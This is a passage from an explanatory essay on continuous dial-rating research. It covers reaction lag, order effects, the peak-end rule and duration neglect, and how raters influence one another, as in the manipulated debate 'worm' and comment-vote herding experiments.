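These tests all use totals or averages over a whole debate. Shuffling the seconds of each viewer's trace would leave the averages unchanged, and the ratings would predict the verdict just as well. The tests therefore support using a trace to estimate a viewer's overall opinion, which a researcher could also get by asking one question, but they don't establish that the peaks and dips are in the right places. Maier adds that even the averages match the verdicts imperfectly, apparently because people give some passages more weight than others.

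Maier gives one example in which the timing mattered. In a 2005 debate, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder defended his wife's right to speak out during the campaign and ended with a declaration of love for her. Many experts and politicians thought this had made a strong impression on viewers, but the moment-by-moment ratings showed no particular effect. Surveys before and after the debate could not have isolated the effect of one remark. The ratings are probably better evidence than the pundits' guesses, although viewers may have been moved without seeing that as a reason to rate the chancellor higher.

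### Order effects and distraction

A rating also depends on what came before it. In a 1987 article that Mitchell quotes, the researcher John Baggaley warned that when people like most of a program, a brief lapse may not lower their ratings as much as it would on its own. He also warned that a decent segment may get lower ratings if it follows several unpopular ones. Fenwick and Rice had found such an effect with advertisements, which almost always got better ratings at the start of a test session than later. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in people who label emotions. Raters compare each recording with what they experienced before, so earlier recordings become anchors for later ones.

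Researchers who test advertisements can control for order effects by showing the ads to different groups in different orders, but they can't reorder the parts of a speech. If the dial trace drifts downward over a 40-minute speech, the speech may have gotten worse, or the audience may have gotten tired or rated the opening generously because they had nothing to compare it with.

Rating can interfere with watching, too. In experiments published in 2011, Maier showed students excerpts from a 2009 state election debate. In one version the candidates explained their positions without interruption, and in the other they argued fiercely. Some students rated with dials, some rated with buttons and some only watched, with 21 to 39 in each group. Rating did no harm in the calm version, but in the heated version the students who rated had more trouble remembering what the candidates said. The choice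 of device made no difference.

The students did not seem to notice. When asked whether operating the device had distracted them, those who saw the heated version disagreed on average, scoring −1.1 for dials and −1.5 for buttons on a scale from −2 (complete disagreement) to +2 (complete agreement). This makes it hard to rely on participants' reports that dials helped them pay attention, such as those from CNN's groups. It also complicates comparing traces with final verdicts, since people who have been rating may base their verdicts on a poorer memory of the debate. A researcher who wants to know how ordinary viewers would judge the whole debate needs a group that watches without rating.

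### Comparing dials with faces

One way to avoid the distraction is to film people's faces while they watch. *From Dials to Facial Coding*, by Kodra, Senechal and colleagues, compared the two methods on a crime drama and a sitcom. Most of the researchers worked for Affectiva, which developed the software for reading facial expressions. For the drama, they had dial data from 184 people but facial data from only 11. For the sitcom, the numbers were 216 and 10. The dial ran from 0 ("disinterest") to 100 ("interest").

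After Kodra and colleagues smoothed the facial data, smiling correlated with the dial trace at 0.66 for the sitcom. For the crime drama, the strongest correlation was with raised outer eyebrows, at −0.75. They conclude that a facial panel about 5 percent the size of a dial panel can produce similar information.

The results don't support replacing dials with cameras. Raised eyebrows correlated with lower interest in the drama but higher interest in the sitcom (+0.43). The correlation between interest and the software's overall measure of positive expression also changed sign, from −0.37 in the drama to +0.53 in the sitcom. Without dial ratings for the same program, someone with the facial data would not have known which way to read it. The strongest correlations may also be overstated, because the researchers tried six facial measures and several degrees of smoothing, and smooth, slowly changing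 series often correlate by chance.

Kodra and colleagues also suggest examining moments when the two methods disagree. They point out that viewers may be so engrossed that they forget to turn the dial, which would leave the trace flat during the best scenes. A camera could help identify these scenes, but researchers would still have to ask viewers what they felt.

### Reaction lag

People need time to notice something, form an opinion and move their hand, so every rating comes late. In *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso (2013) measured this delay in recorded conversations. Raters had moved a cursor to show how active a speaker seemed (activation) and how positive (valence). The researchers chose five moments when the speaker showed an obvious emotion, then looked for when each of six raters responded.

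The average delay was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 seconds for valence, and most delays were between one and six seconds. Delays varied widely between raters even for the same event, ranging from 1.4 to 9.9 seconds for valence at one of the five moments. Half of the speaking turns in these recordings lasted less than 2.76 seconds, so a rating not corrected for the delay would often be matched to the wrong turn.

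To correct the delay automatically, Mariooryad and Busso shifted the ratings earlier in small steps, up to 15 seconds, and checked how well they matched the speaker's facial movements at each step. They measured the match by mutual information, which is how much knowing one series reduces uncertainty about the other. In the simplest case, with one facial measure and one trace that both follow a bell-shaped distribution, it depends only on their correlation *r*:

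mutual information = −½ log(1 − *r*²)

If the correlation is 0.3 without a shift and 0.5 with a three-second shift, the mutual information rises from about 0.05 to 0.14. The researchers would choose the three-second shift if the mutual information did not rise further. In practice they used 23 facial measures at once and chose the earliest peak to avoid unrealistically long delays.

Software trained on the corrected ratings to recognize emotions was usually more accurate, but a simple correction often worked just as well. When the software classified valence as high or low from faces, its accuracy was 67.5 percent with uncorrected ratings, 70.8 percent with ratings corrected for the estimated delay, and 72.4 percent with all ratings shifted back by two seconds.

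*Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), a study of how people label laughter, used a more direct method. The researchers inserted six clips in which they knew exactly when the laughter started and stopped, measured each annotator's average delay on those clips, and shifted that person's other ratings by the same amount. Dial researchers could easily do this during the practice video. It would not remove all the error, because a person's delay isn't constant. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) notes that the delay depends on the person's age, their concentration and the behavior they are rating, and describes a system that applies different delays to different kinds of sound.

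Shifting the trace earlier to correct for delay also can't sharpen a reaction that is spread out. If a joke ends at the twentieth second and people turn their dials between one and six seconds later, the panel's average will rise gradually over five seconds. Moving the trace back by three seconds roughly aligns the middle of the rise with the end of the joke, but a speaker can say another sentence in five seconds. Researchers can therefore use a panel's trace to find the passage people reacted to, but usually not the exact phrase. The same problem with delay affects people who rate an AI agent while it acts, but not annotators who mark up a finished text.

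### Keeping the changes and discarding the levels

Correcting the timing does not make the ratings comparable. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions* (Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, 2021) reviews studies in which people tracked emotions with a cursor. Agreement was excellent when each recording showed one fairly steady emotion and the researchers compared average ratings across recordings. Within recordings where the emotion changed substantially, the average alpha fell to 0.53 for valence and 0.69 for activation.

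Another study in their review separated the average level of a trace from its movements. For valence, alpha was 0.92 for the average level, but only 0.49 for the average size of a rise and 0.45 for the average size of a fall. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Raters agreed on how positive a recording was overall, but much less on how far its positivity rose and fell. They agreed more about changes in emotional intensity, with alphas of 0.74 for rises and 0.68 for falls, so agreement on movements depends partly on what people are rating.

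Yannakakis and colleagues recommend treating ratings as ordinal, using them to rank moments without relying on the exact numbers. Their main reason is that people judge by comparison. They cite the psychologist Harry Helson, who argued that we experience things relative to a baseline set by what we have encountered before. If the baseline moves during a session, a 60 at the start and a 60 half an hour later may stand for different experiences. The review also cites experiments on emotional intensity in which pairwise comparisons gave alphas of 0.94 to 0.98, while numerical ratings gave 0.82 to 0.87.

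Researchers usually record whether a continuous trace rises or falls, or how fast it changes. If one viewer goes from 40 to 55 and another from 70 to 75, both count as a rise, and it doesn't matter that the second viewer uses the upper end of the scale. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) uses the rate of change, arguing that absolute values amplify the ambiguity in people's ratings. *PAGAN* (2019), which describes an online tool for rating videos, recommends scales without a top or bottom, so that someone who starts high can always go higher.

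Some of the evidence is in tension with this advice, because the high alpha is for the average level, which researchers are supposed to discard, and the low alphas are for the size of rises and falls. The advice makes sense for comparing moments within one recording, since the average level is the same for all of them, but less sense for a television network comparing two pilots. Poor agreement about the size of a change also doesn't show how well people agree about its direction, which is easier to judge. However, keeping only the direction makes a slight dip count the same as a collapse.

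Looking at changes has another advantage for a latched dial. If the dial stays at 70 after the viewer stops paying attention, it shows no change, so the leftover value no longer counts as fresh approval. The data then mainly record when the viewer acted, as with a push button. But they also don't show the continued approval of a viewer who is still enjoying every second and sees no reason to touch the dial.

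### What the dial asks

None of these corrections helps if people are answering the wrong question. The low ratings that nearly got Baggaley's presenter fired may have accurately measured visual appeal, but Baggaley considered it debatable whether moment-by-moment appeal could predict how much people learn.

Like CNN's debate researchers, other researchers have let participants decide what to judge. In the 2017 field study, participants read that what they considered good or bad was "left entirely to you". Waldvogel and colleagues used a similarly general instruction and suspect that it contributed to their uneven results, because one viewer may have rated a candidate's likability while another rated competence. They recommend testing more specific instructions against general ones. Such tests would be worthwhile, although the Program Analyzer's tests of liking and interest showed that more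 specific labels don't always change the answers.

Knowing whether something was useful to viewers would often be more valuable than knowing whether they liked it or agreed with it. Viewers can report some useful things immediately, such as confusion, but they may not know whether an explanation was worth their time until they have heard the rest of it or tried to use it. Boyd and Hughes had people rate their feelings the first time they watched a video and its usefulness the second time. By the second viewing, people knew how the video ended, but they were no longer giving their first reactions, and they had to watch everything twice.

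## Experiments on how moments add up to an overall judgment

In the German debate studies, a viewer's average rating of a candidate predicted the later verdict well but not perfectly, apparently because some passages counted for more than others. Psychologists have studied how moments combine into an overall judgment since the early 1990s, mostly with short films and painful procedures. They record people's ratings during an experience, ask for an overall judgment afterward, and look for the rule that best predicts the judgment from the ratings. The choice of rule can change which of two programs looks better.

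### Three scores for the same program

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a remembered experience largely by its most intense moment and its last. The simplest version of the rule averages the ratings of those two moments. Suppose a panel rates program A 60 in each of its five minutes, and rates program B 40, 40, 90, 40 and 70. A has the higher mean, 60 to 56, but B has the higher peak-end score, 80 to 60. A network choosing between the two as pilots would therefore pick A if it used the mean and B if it used the peak-end score.

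Now suppose the producers add two minutes to A, and the panel rates both at 50.

| Program | Ratings by minute | Total | Mean | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40, 40, 90, 40, 70 | 280 | 56 | 80 |
| A, extended | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 50, 50 | 400 | 57 | 55 |

The extra minutes raise A's total by a third but lower its mean and its peak-end score. The longer version should please viewers more if they add up their moments, but less if they average them or remember only the peak and the end.

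A total also depends on where zero is. If 50 on the dial means indifference, it makes more sense to count points above or below 50. A's first five minutes then total 50 points, and two more minutes of indifference add nothing. Moving zero can change how the programs rank by total, but not how they rank by mean or peak-end score. The choice of zero also matters when developers sum rewards over the parts of an AI's output.

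### Does a longer film feel like more?

To test whether people add up their moments, the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman varied how long an experience lasted. In the first experiment in their 1993 paper, *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, 32 students watched short films while moving a slider to show how good or bad they felt. Six of the test films were pleasant, such as a puppy playing with a flower or waves breaking on a beach. Six were disturbing, including a medical film of an amputation. None of the twelve had a plot. Each film came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw the long version of some films and the short version of others. After each film, the students marked a 100-millimeter line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

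Making the pleasant films three times as long raised the average judgment only from 49.7 to 52.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The longer disturbing films were judged more uncomfortable than the short ones (65.3 against 55.2), but the slider ratings showed that people also felt worse from moment to moment as these films went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the peak and the end of each person's trace, the correlation between a film's length and its overall judgment was 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for disturbing ones. They called this duration neglect, meaning that length has little or no effect on the overall judgment beyond its effect on how people feel at the time. The students did notice the difference in length, and estimated that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

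The results for the film of the waves are especially hard to explain by addition. Average ratings stayed positive throughout the long version, though they declined toward the end. If viewers had added up their pleasure, the long version would have scored higher, but it scored 45.2 and the short version scored 50.9. Only 16 students saw each version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The experiment is less convincing as evidence for the peak-end rule, because a plain average would probably have predicted the overall judgments about as well. The sum of a viewer's peak and end ratings correlated with the overall judgment at 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for disturbing ones. But the researchers had chosen films that people rated steadily, so the peak, the end and the mean were usually close together. They also calculated the mean, but dropped it because it "offered no new information".

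In a second experiment, 96 students watched the same films without sliders and then ranked them for use in a pleasant or an unpleasant compilation. Half of them knew about the ranking task beforehand. Among these students, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.06 for pleasant films and 0.24 for disturbing ones, almost the same as the 0.10 and 0.26 in the first experiment. So the slider doesn't seem to have caused duration neglect. Their average rankings also agreed closely with the first group's judgments, with correlations of 0.81 for pleasant films and 0.86 for disturbing ones.

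This is some evidence that rating an experience as it happens need not change the later judgment of it, but the two experiments also differed in when people judged the films and what they judged. In addition, the films were easy to follow, whereas Maier's students had more trouble remembering a heated debate if they had been rating it.

The other half of the students learned about the ranking task only after they had seen all the films. They ranked the disturbing films much as the other groups had judged them, but their rankings of the pleasant films correlated at only 0.48 with the first experiment's judgments, with the puppy film ranked higher and the waves film lower. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that these students were partly ranking the idea of each film, and the idea of a puppy with a flower is more appealing than the idea of waves. If so, a viewer's final verdict can change within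 an hour depending on what the viewer expects to be asked, so it is not a fixed standard.

### Pain that tapers off

Adding discomfort to an experience can make people judge it less bad overall. In an experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second only adds five more minutes of discomfort. This and other experiments on discomfort challenged the assumption that making the parts worse can't make the whole better. Ariely's *Combining Experiences Over Time* (1998) points out that much of the psychological research on experience had made this assumption, at least implicitly.

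*When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) reports a similar result for people's own pain. Kahneman, Fredrickson and two colleagues had people hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose by one degree. The water was still uncomfortable, but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, most people chose the longer one.

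Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in hospitals. They asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. In an early report on 101 patients, which Fredrickson and Kahneman summarize, the procedure took from 4 to 69 minutes. Its length did not significantly predict how bad patients said it had been, either right afterward or a month later, but the worst pain and the pain in the last few minutes together predicted their judgments well. The full study, published in 1996, covered 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Judgments of total pain correlated strongly with the peak pain and with the pain in the last three minutes.

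These studies make it very unlikely that people judge an experience by adding up its moments, but they less clearly show that people ignore everything except the peak and the end. Someone who averaged every rating would also have preferred the longer series, because the mean of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, while the mean of 2, 5, 8 and 4 is 4.75. Averaging would also favor the longer water trial, because the milder half-minute lowers its average discomfort.

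*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the largest summary of this research, combined 174 results and found an average correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall judgments (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). The plain mean predicted judgments about as well as the peak-end score, which confirms that the two rules are hard to tell apart. The peak-end score predicted judgments better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend did, and duration had essentially no effect.

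This is not surprising, because an experience with a high peak and a good ending usually has a high mean. The two rules give different scores for uneven programs like B, and a researcher who averages the trace will misjudge those programs most. Neither rule fully predicts people's overall judgments. With a correlation of 0.58, the peak-end score accounts for only about a third of the variation in them. Some of the rest must be noise in the ratings, but some may come from moments that matter for reasons neither rule captures.

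### Advertisements that build to a peak

Advertisers care how moments combine because they can rearrange an ad or pay for a longer one. *Patterns of Affective Reactions to Advertisements* (Baumgartner, Sujan and Padgett, 1997) reports three studies of viewers' moment-by-moment emotions and their overall judgments. In the first, overall judgments depended mostly on the peak and the final moment. Viewers also preferred ads during which their feelings improved quickly. The second study found the same under more realistic viewing conditions, and the researchers ruled out the explanation that viewers remembered the last few seconds best.

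Length was only weakly related to how much people liked an ad. The third study helps explain why, since making an ad longer could raise or lower its rating, depending on how the extra time changed the peak and the ending. Ten extra seconds that build toward a better climax help, while ten more seconds after the climax may weaken the ending. These effects would tend to cancel out across many different ads, so length may still affect a particular ad even though the overall correlation is weak.

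Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that viewers adapt to how an ad makes them feel, which would make a late peak stand out more. This fits Helson's idea of a shifting baseline. If viewers do adapt, a dial reading of 80 near the end of an ad also reflects the duller seconds before it, and cutting those seconds could lower the reading.

### How much the last act of a pilot counts

The peak-end rule fixes in advance which moments matter. Hui, Meyvis and Assael instead estimated the importance of each part of a program from data that CBS had collected on its pilots. In *Analyzing Moment-to-Moment Data Using a Bayesian Functional Linear Model* (2014), they multiply the viewer's rating at each moment by a weight for that moment and add up the results. They then allow for extra effects of the highest and lowest points. In outline, the model is

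verdict = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *p* × peak + *q* × trough + error

where *x*₁ is the rating at the first moment, *w*₁ is the weight of that moment, and *b* is a constant. If all the weights are equal and *p* and *q* are zero, the verdict depends only on the mean. If only the last moment and the peak have any weight, the model becomes the peak-end rule. The researchers could therefore let the data choose between these rules or settle on something in between.

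The last fifth of a pilot counted about four times as much as each of the earlier fifths, while peaks and troughs mattered little. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, each of the first four fifths gets one-eighth and the last fifth gets one-half. Applied to the two imaginary programs, and leaving out the small effects of peaks and troughs, this gives

A: (60 + 60 + 60 + 60)/8 + 60/2 = 60

B: (40 + 40 + 90 + 40)/8 + 70/2 = 61.25

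B still wins, but by about one point instead of 20, and it wins because of its ending. The extended version of A drops to about 54 because its last fifth falls entirely within the two weaker minutes.

One possible reason is that endings settle what a story was about. Consistent with this, the last fifth mattered more for procedural dramas, which usually solve a case within the episode, than for serials, whose stories continue the next week. Similarly, new acquaintances in an earlier experiment by Fredrickson judged their whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the final conversation, but only if they thought they were meeting for the last time. Those who expected to meet again had also just had that conversation, so recency can't explain the difference.

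Another possible explanation for the weight of the last fifth is that some viewers, late in a program, stop rating the current scene and set the dial to their opinion of the whole show. Their last readings would then already be their overall judgment. Fredrickson and Kahneman rejected this explanation for their own films because a viewer's peak rating helped predict the overall judgment even after they controlled for the end rating. That argument does not apply to the CBS pilots, where peaks added little to the prediction.

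Test audiences also sit through the whole program. A dull first half may barely lower a pilot's rating among people who have agreed to stay, but viewers at home can leave before the ending. A producer who moved all the best material to the last ten minutes because of these weights would be assuming that home viewers stay to the end too.

### Finding the scenes that matter

Neither the peak-end rule nor a set of weights for each fifth of a program identifies particular scenes. Poß, Liebl and colleagues (2019), in *Super-Consistent Estimation of Points of Impact in Nonparametric Regression with Functional Predictors*, developed a statistical method for finding them. It is a difficult problem because a person's rating at one second is nearly the same as at the next, so many neighboring seconds predict the verdict about equally well. The method therefore compares each rating with those around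 it. If *X*(*s*) is a viewer's rating at time *s*, and *d* is a short interval, the method calculates

*X*(*s*) − ½[*X*(*s* − *d*) + *X*(*s* + *d*)]

If a viewer's rating was 40 at one moment, 60 shortly before and 50 shortly after, the method subtracts the average of the two neighboring ratings, 55, from 40 to get −15. It calculates this for every viewer at every moment, then identifies the moments when the difference is most closely related to whether the viewer's final verdict was good or bad.

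The researchers tried the method on ratings from 65 people who had watched 112 seconds of a documentary about the persecution of people with albinism in Africa. Afterward, 48 percent said they felt negative. The method picked out a close-up of the frightened main character's moving eyes and a line about the money someone had made by selling a person's body parts. Ratings at these two moments scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating the viewers who felt negative from the rest. Two versions of the peak-end rule scored 0.20 and 0.34.

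That comparison favors the new method, which searched the whole clip for the moments that best fitted these 65 people, while the peak-end rule involves no such search. A fair test would use the two scenes to predict the verdicts of new viewers. The study does show a practical weakness of the peak-end rule. Viewers reached their peaks at very different times across the whole clip, so even if each person's peak strongly affected their verdict, an editor could not have found a single peak to improve.

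Practitioners look for influential scenes by eye. In *Entertainment Research*, published by Dialsmith, a company that sells dial testing, the researcher Aaron Paquette describes a comedy pilot that men unexpectedly liked more than women did. About two-thirds of the way through, the men's ratings peaked at a climactic scene, but the women's did not. Paquette concluded that this scene had influenced the men's ratings of everything after it and their overall evaluation. He may be right, but dials stay where people leave them, so high readings after the peak are weak evidence that the scene changed how the men felt about what followed. The men might also have preferred the show for other reasons. To check his conclusion, the producers would have had to test a version without the scene.

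### Lived and remembered experience

When people's moment-by-moment ratings disagree with their overall judgment, a researcher has to decide which to trust. Better measurement can't fully settle this, because people may report both accurately. For example, a viewer may enjoy most of a film and still think it was bad.

Kahneman favors judging an experience as it was lived. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue that anyone who thinks nine equally painful daily injections are worse than seven by the pain of the last two has accepted that suffering adds up. By that standard, the people who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial made a mistake, because it included all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman's view that "confusing experience with the memory of it is a compelling cognitive illusion". Daily Philosophy's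 *The Memories of Our Experiences* describes an experiencing self that suffers and a remembering self that makes the decisions. If we let judgments based on memory guide what we do to people, we may keep choosing things that feel worse for longer.

In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether a milder ending would lessen the memory of pain. They randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have the tip of the instrument left in place for a short time at the end of the procedure. The extra time can only add discomfort, so someone who cares only about the experience as lived should object to it. But someone who cares about memory might call it a kindness, particularly if patients who remember the procedure as less painful are more willing to come back for an examination they need.

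Pain is an unusually favorable example for Kahneman's side, because nothing that happens later can make a painful minute hurt less. The value of other moments depends on what follows. A viewer may turn the dial down during the long set-up of a joke and then laugh at the punch line. The low reading accurately records how much they were enjoying themselves, but it badly underestimates what the set-up contributed, and an editor who cut the set-up would ruin the joke. Similarly, someone who learns from a program that their savings won't cover their retirement will probably dislike hearing it, but may be very glad a year later that they did. Adding up the moments more carefully would not correct either rating, because people gave it before they had the information they needed.

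Some of Kahneman's own evidence also fits this side of the argument. With Carmon, Kahneman asked people in simulated queues how they felt as they waited. People who joined an unusually short queue felt good for a long time, even if it moved slowly, because they expected to be done soon. When they stopped expecting this, their mood dropped sharply, and their overall judgment reflected only the disappointment. The earlier minutes were pleasant because people were wrong about the queue, so it seems reasonable for them to give those minutes less weight once they knew, though this could also be seen as neglect of many pleasant minutes.

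Fredrickson's review *Extracting meaning from past affective experiences* calls the evidence for the peak-end rule "robust, but qualified" and recommends that researchers also ask what particular moments meant to people. That seems right for most of what dial researchers test. There is a strong case for using the sum or average of the moments to measure how much pain, boredom or discomfort people went through. For a story, an argument or a piece of advice, the judgment of the whole deserves more weight, because much of each part's value depends on the other parts.

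That doesn't justify every verdict that ignores part of the experience. The film of the waves had no plot, so nothing in its last minute could have changed what the first minute meant. Replaying parts of an experience may help to separate forgetting from reinterpretation. A viewer who had forgotten an enjoyable passage might raise their verdict after seeing it again, while a viewer who now understands the passage differently would probably keep the same verdict. Emotion researchers already use replay to help people relive an episode and describe it more fully. At the end of a film, viewers can't yet tell whether an unwelcome fact was useful, so researchers have to ask again weeks or months later. The same is true of advice from a chatbot.

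## Experiments on how raters influence one another

People often rate things while they can see or hear how others are reacting, although the research on remembered experience treats a viewer's final verdict as that person's own. Members of a dial panel can influence one another through laughter, facial expressions or a visible score, which changes the panel's ratings. When a broadcaster shows the worm, viewers at home may also change their opinion of the debate, but this doesn't affect the ratings. Researchers have tested the effect on home viewers much more thoroughly, but the effect on panel members matters more to anyone who wants to use the ratings as data, including AI developers.

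### The doctored worm

Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, report an experiment they ran during a live British election debate on April 29, 2010, a week before the vote. They paid 150 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, £20 each to watch it, and randomly sent 75 to each of two lecture theaters. Both groups saw a worm that Davis controlled with a keyboard from an office, but that supposedly showed the reactions of undecided voters.

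Davis moved a baseline up and down to fit the debate, and a program generated two biased lines from it. In one theater, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown spoke, the line rose 25 percent more steeply than the baseline and fell 25 percent less steeply. When Brown's opponents spoke, it did the reverse. The line in the other theater favored Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, in the same way. Both lines were therefore biased against the third candidate, David Cameron. The researchers told the students the study was about memory, and afterward asked them who had won.

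| Named as winner | Saw the pro-Brown line | Saw the pro-Clegg line |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for each student's earlier preference for prime minister. It also remained among students who said they disagreed with the worm. Only 13 percent were sure that someone had manipulated the worm, and the pattern was the same among students who suspected nothing. Broadcasters therefore can't assume that viewers who distrust the worm will ignore it.

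The line also affected whom students wanted as prime minister. Just over a third were undecided before the debate and 10 percent afterward. Most of those who made up their minds moved toward the candidate the line favored. The effect was also significant among students who had already named a preference.

The evidence that the worm influenced votes is weaker. The students rated how much the debate would influence their vote on a scale from 1 to 7, and 65 percent of those who still planned to vote answered 5 or higher. Davis and colleagues conclude that the worm influenced voting intentions, but the question was about the whole debate, and they don't report whether the two groups planned to vote differently. They also couldn't follow the students until election day, because research ethics required them to reveal the deception right after the experiment.

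The next day the researchers surveyed 61 other students on the campus who had watched the debate elsewhere. Their answers about who had won were spread much more evenly across the three candidates. Larger polls had Cameron winning, so the biased lines probably hurt Cameron's standing in both theaters. But the researchers did not randomly assign these students, who had also had a day to see the news coverage. The experiment is good evidence that opposite lines push viewers in opposite directions, but it doesn't measure how much an honest worm changes opinions compared with no worm.

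The experiment also took place on one campus, and almost all participants were aged 18 to 25. Everyone who saw the same line sat in the same room, so if a few loud Clegg supporters happened to be in the pro-Clegg theater, their reactions would have looked like an effect of the line.

Worms in real broadcasts can be biased by accident because the panels are small. ITV used 20 undecided voters in 2010, and the BBC used 12 for each candidate. In the University of Bristol's *Voters swayed by interactive 'worm' graph during election debate*, Bowers warns that one or two people could influence the line by always supporting the same candidate. If one member of a panel of 12 keeps a 100-point dial at 100 instead of 50, the average rises by about 4 points. If two members do this, it rises by about 8.

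### Other experiments with on-screen lines

Davis and colleagues were responding to two earlier experiments. One was among the four reported in *Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007). Participants in groups of 15 to 20 turned dials while they watched clips of a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. They believed a line on the screen showed their own group's average, but the researchers had programmed it in advance. Participants thought the candidate favored by the line had performed better.

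Davis and colleagues point out that the debate was years old, that nobody in the study could vote for either candidate, and that participants who were turning dials might compare their own movements with the line. This last feature makes the experiment more like sitting on a panel that can see its own average than like watching television at home. The false average changed participants' later judgments, so it could plausibly have changed their dial readings too.

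In the other experiment, by Weaver, Huck and Brosius, 253 students watched singers on the German version of *Pop Idol* along with a rating line that supposedly came from young adults who had watched earlier. Students who saw a negative line rated the performances lower and enjoyed them less than students who saw a neutral one. A positive line made no difference.

Dan Schill, who helped run CNN's dial groups, called these two studies valuable but argued that voters watching a real debate have much more at stake than students in an artificial experiment (quoted in Schechner, *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*). The 2010 experiment answers most of this objection, since the debate was live and the students could vote the following week. *Dialed In* (Saks, Compton and colleagues, 2016) again found that on-screen lines changed students' ratings of candidates, regardless of party. All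 of this evidence comes from experiments, mostly with students, so the effect could be smaller for older voters with firmer loyalties.

### Applause and laughter

An audience's reactions can influence viewers even without a graph. In two other experiments, Fein and colleagues showed some people an intact debate and others a version with either the candidates' one-liners or the audience's reaction to them removed. Without the applause and laughter, people didn't find Reagan's famous one-liners particularly noteworthy. In the fourth experiment, people watched the last debate of an ongoing campaign in a room with actors whom the researchers had told how to react. Judgments of the candidates shifted substantially in all four experiments.

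Fein and colleagues think this happens because it is hard to tell who is winning a debate, so people treat other people's reactions as evidence. That can be sensible, but audible reactions are a poor measure of how many people agree. In MPR News' *Can Americans live without political theater?* (2011), Fein says they can suggest "much more consensus about a particular point than there really is."

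Other people's reactions could easily affect dial traces. In *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, Stewart, Eubanks and colleagues (2018) had 34 people in West Texas turn dials during the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Applause and cheering in the hall were related to how much the panel members liked the candidate who was speaking, and this relationship depended on the members' party. Laughter was not related to their liking. The study was observational, so the hall may have applauded lines that the panel would have liked anyway.

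To find out whether the applause influenced the ratings, researchers would have to play the debate to one panel with the applause and to another without it, as Fein and colleagues did with their edited tapes. Repeating the measurement with a second panel that hears the same applause would not answer the question, because both panels can follow the studio audience and produce closely matching traces.

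### Watching with someone else

The best evidence on how raters influence one another comes from people tested in pairs. Ramanathan and McGill (2007), in *Consuming with Others*, had students move a joystick to show how much they liked a comedy sketch from moment to moment. Some watched alone, some sat next to another student with a partition between them, and some sat next to a student whose face they could see. A computer recorded their ratings every second.

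The ratings of students who could see each other rose and fell together, but only over periods longer than about 30 seconds. They still reacted differently to individual jokes. According to Chicago Booth, students who sat together but were separated by a partition had ratings no more closely matched than those of students who watched alone. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly recorded pairs watching a short film. Pairs who exchanged more glances had more similar ratings.

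Students whose ratings moved together also liked the film more afterward. McGill suggests that people enjoy the rapport and then attribute the good feeling to the film. If so, a network that tests a pilot with a friendly theater audience may overestimate how much someone watching alone will like it.

These results are a problem for producers because a scene often lasts between 30 seconds and a few minutes, and over that length of time the students' ratings reflected their partner's mood as well as the sketch. A partition prevented this in the laboratory, and dial researchers could try one too. But it would not block the sound of laughter, and we can't tell from experiments on pairs how strong the effect is among 25 people who are mostly looking at a screen.

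People may also hide their reactions from the group. The CBS audience laughed at *All in the Family* while turning the dials toward dislike, and if Lear was right that they were embarrassed, they may have been hiding their enjoyment. The group's influence would then have made their ratings disagree with their laughter, so a researcher can't always detect such influence by looking for people who react alike.

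### Visible votes

The largest randomized test of herding, *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), used a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly manipulated the initial ratings of comments. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Taylor explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013) that they had to randomize because a comment with many early up-votes may simply be good, and would attract more up-votes anyway.

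A false up-vote on a comment made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and raised the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. A false down-vote led some readers to add more down-votes and others to correct it with up-votes, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, technology or general news.

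At least part of the false votes' effect was a change of opinion, because the share of up-votes changed within the groups of readers the researchers examined. Taylor reports little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, which could have changed the share without changing anyone's opinion.

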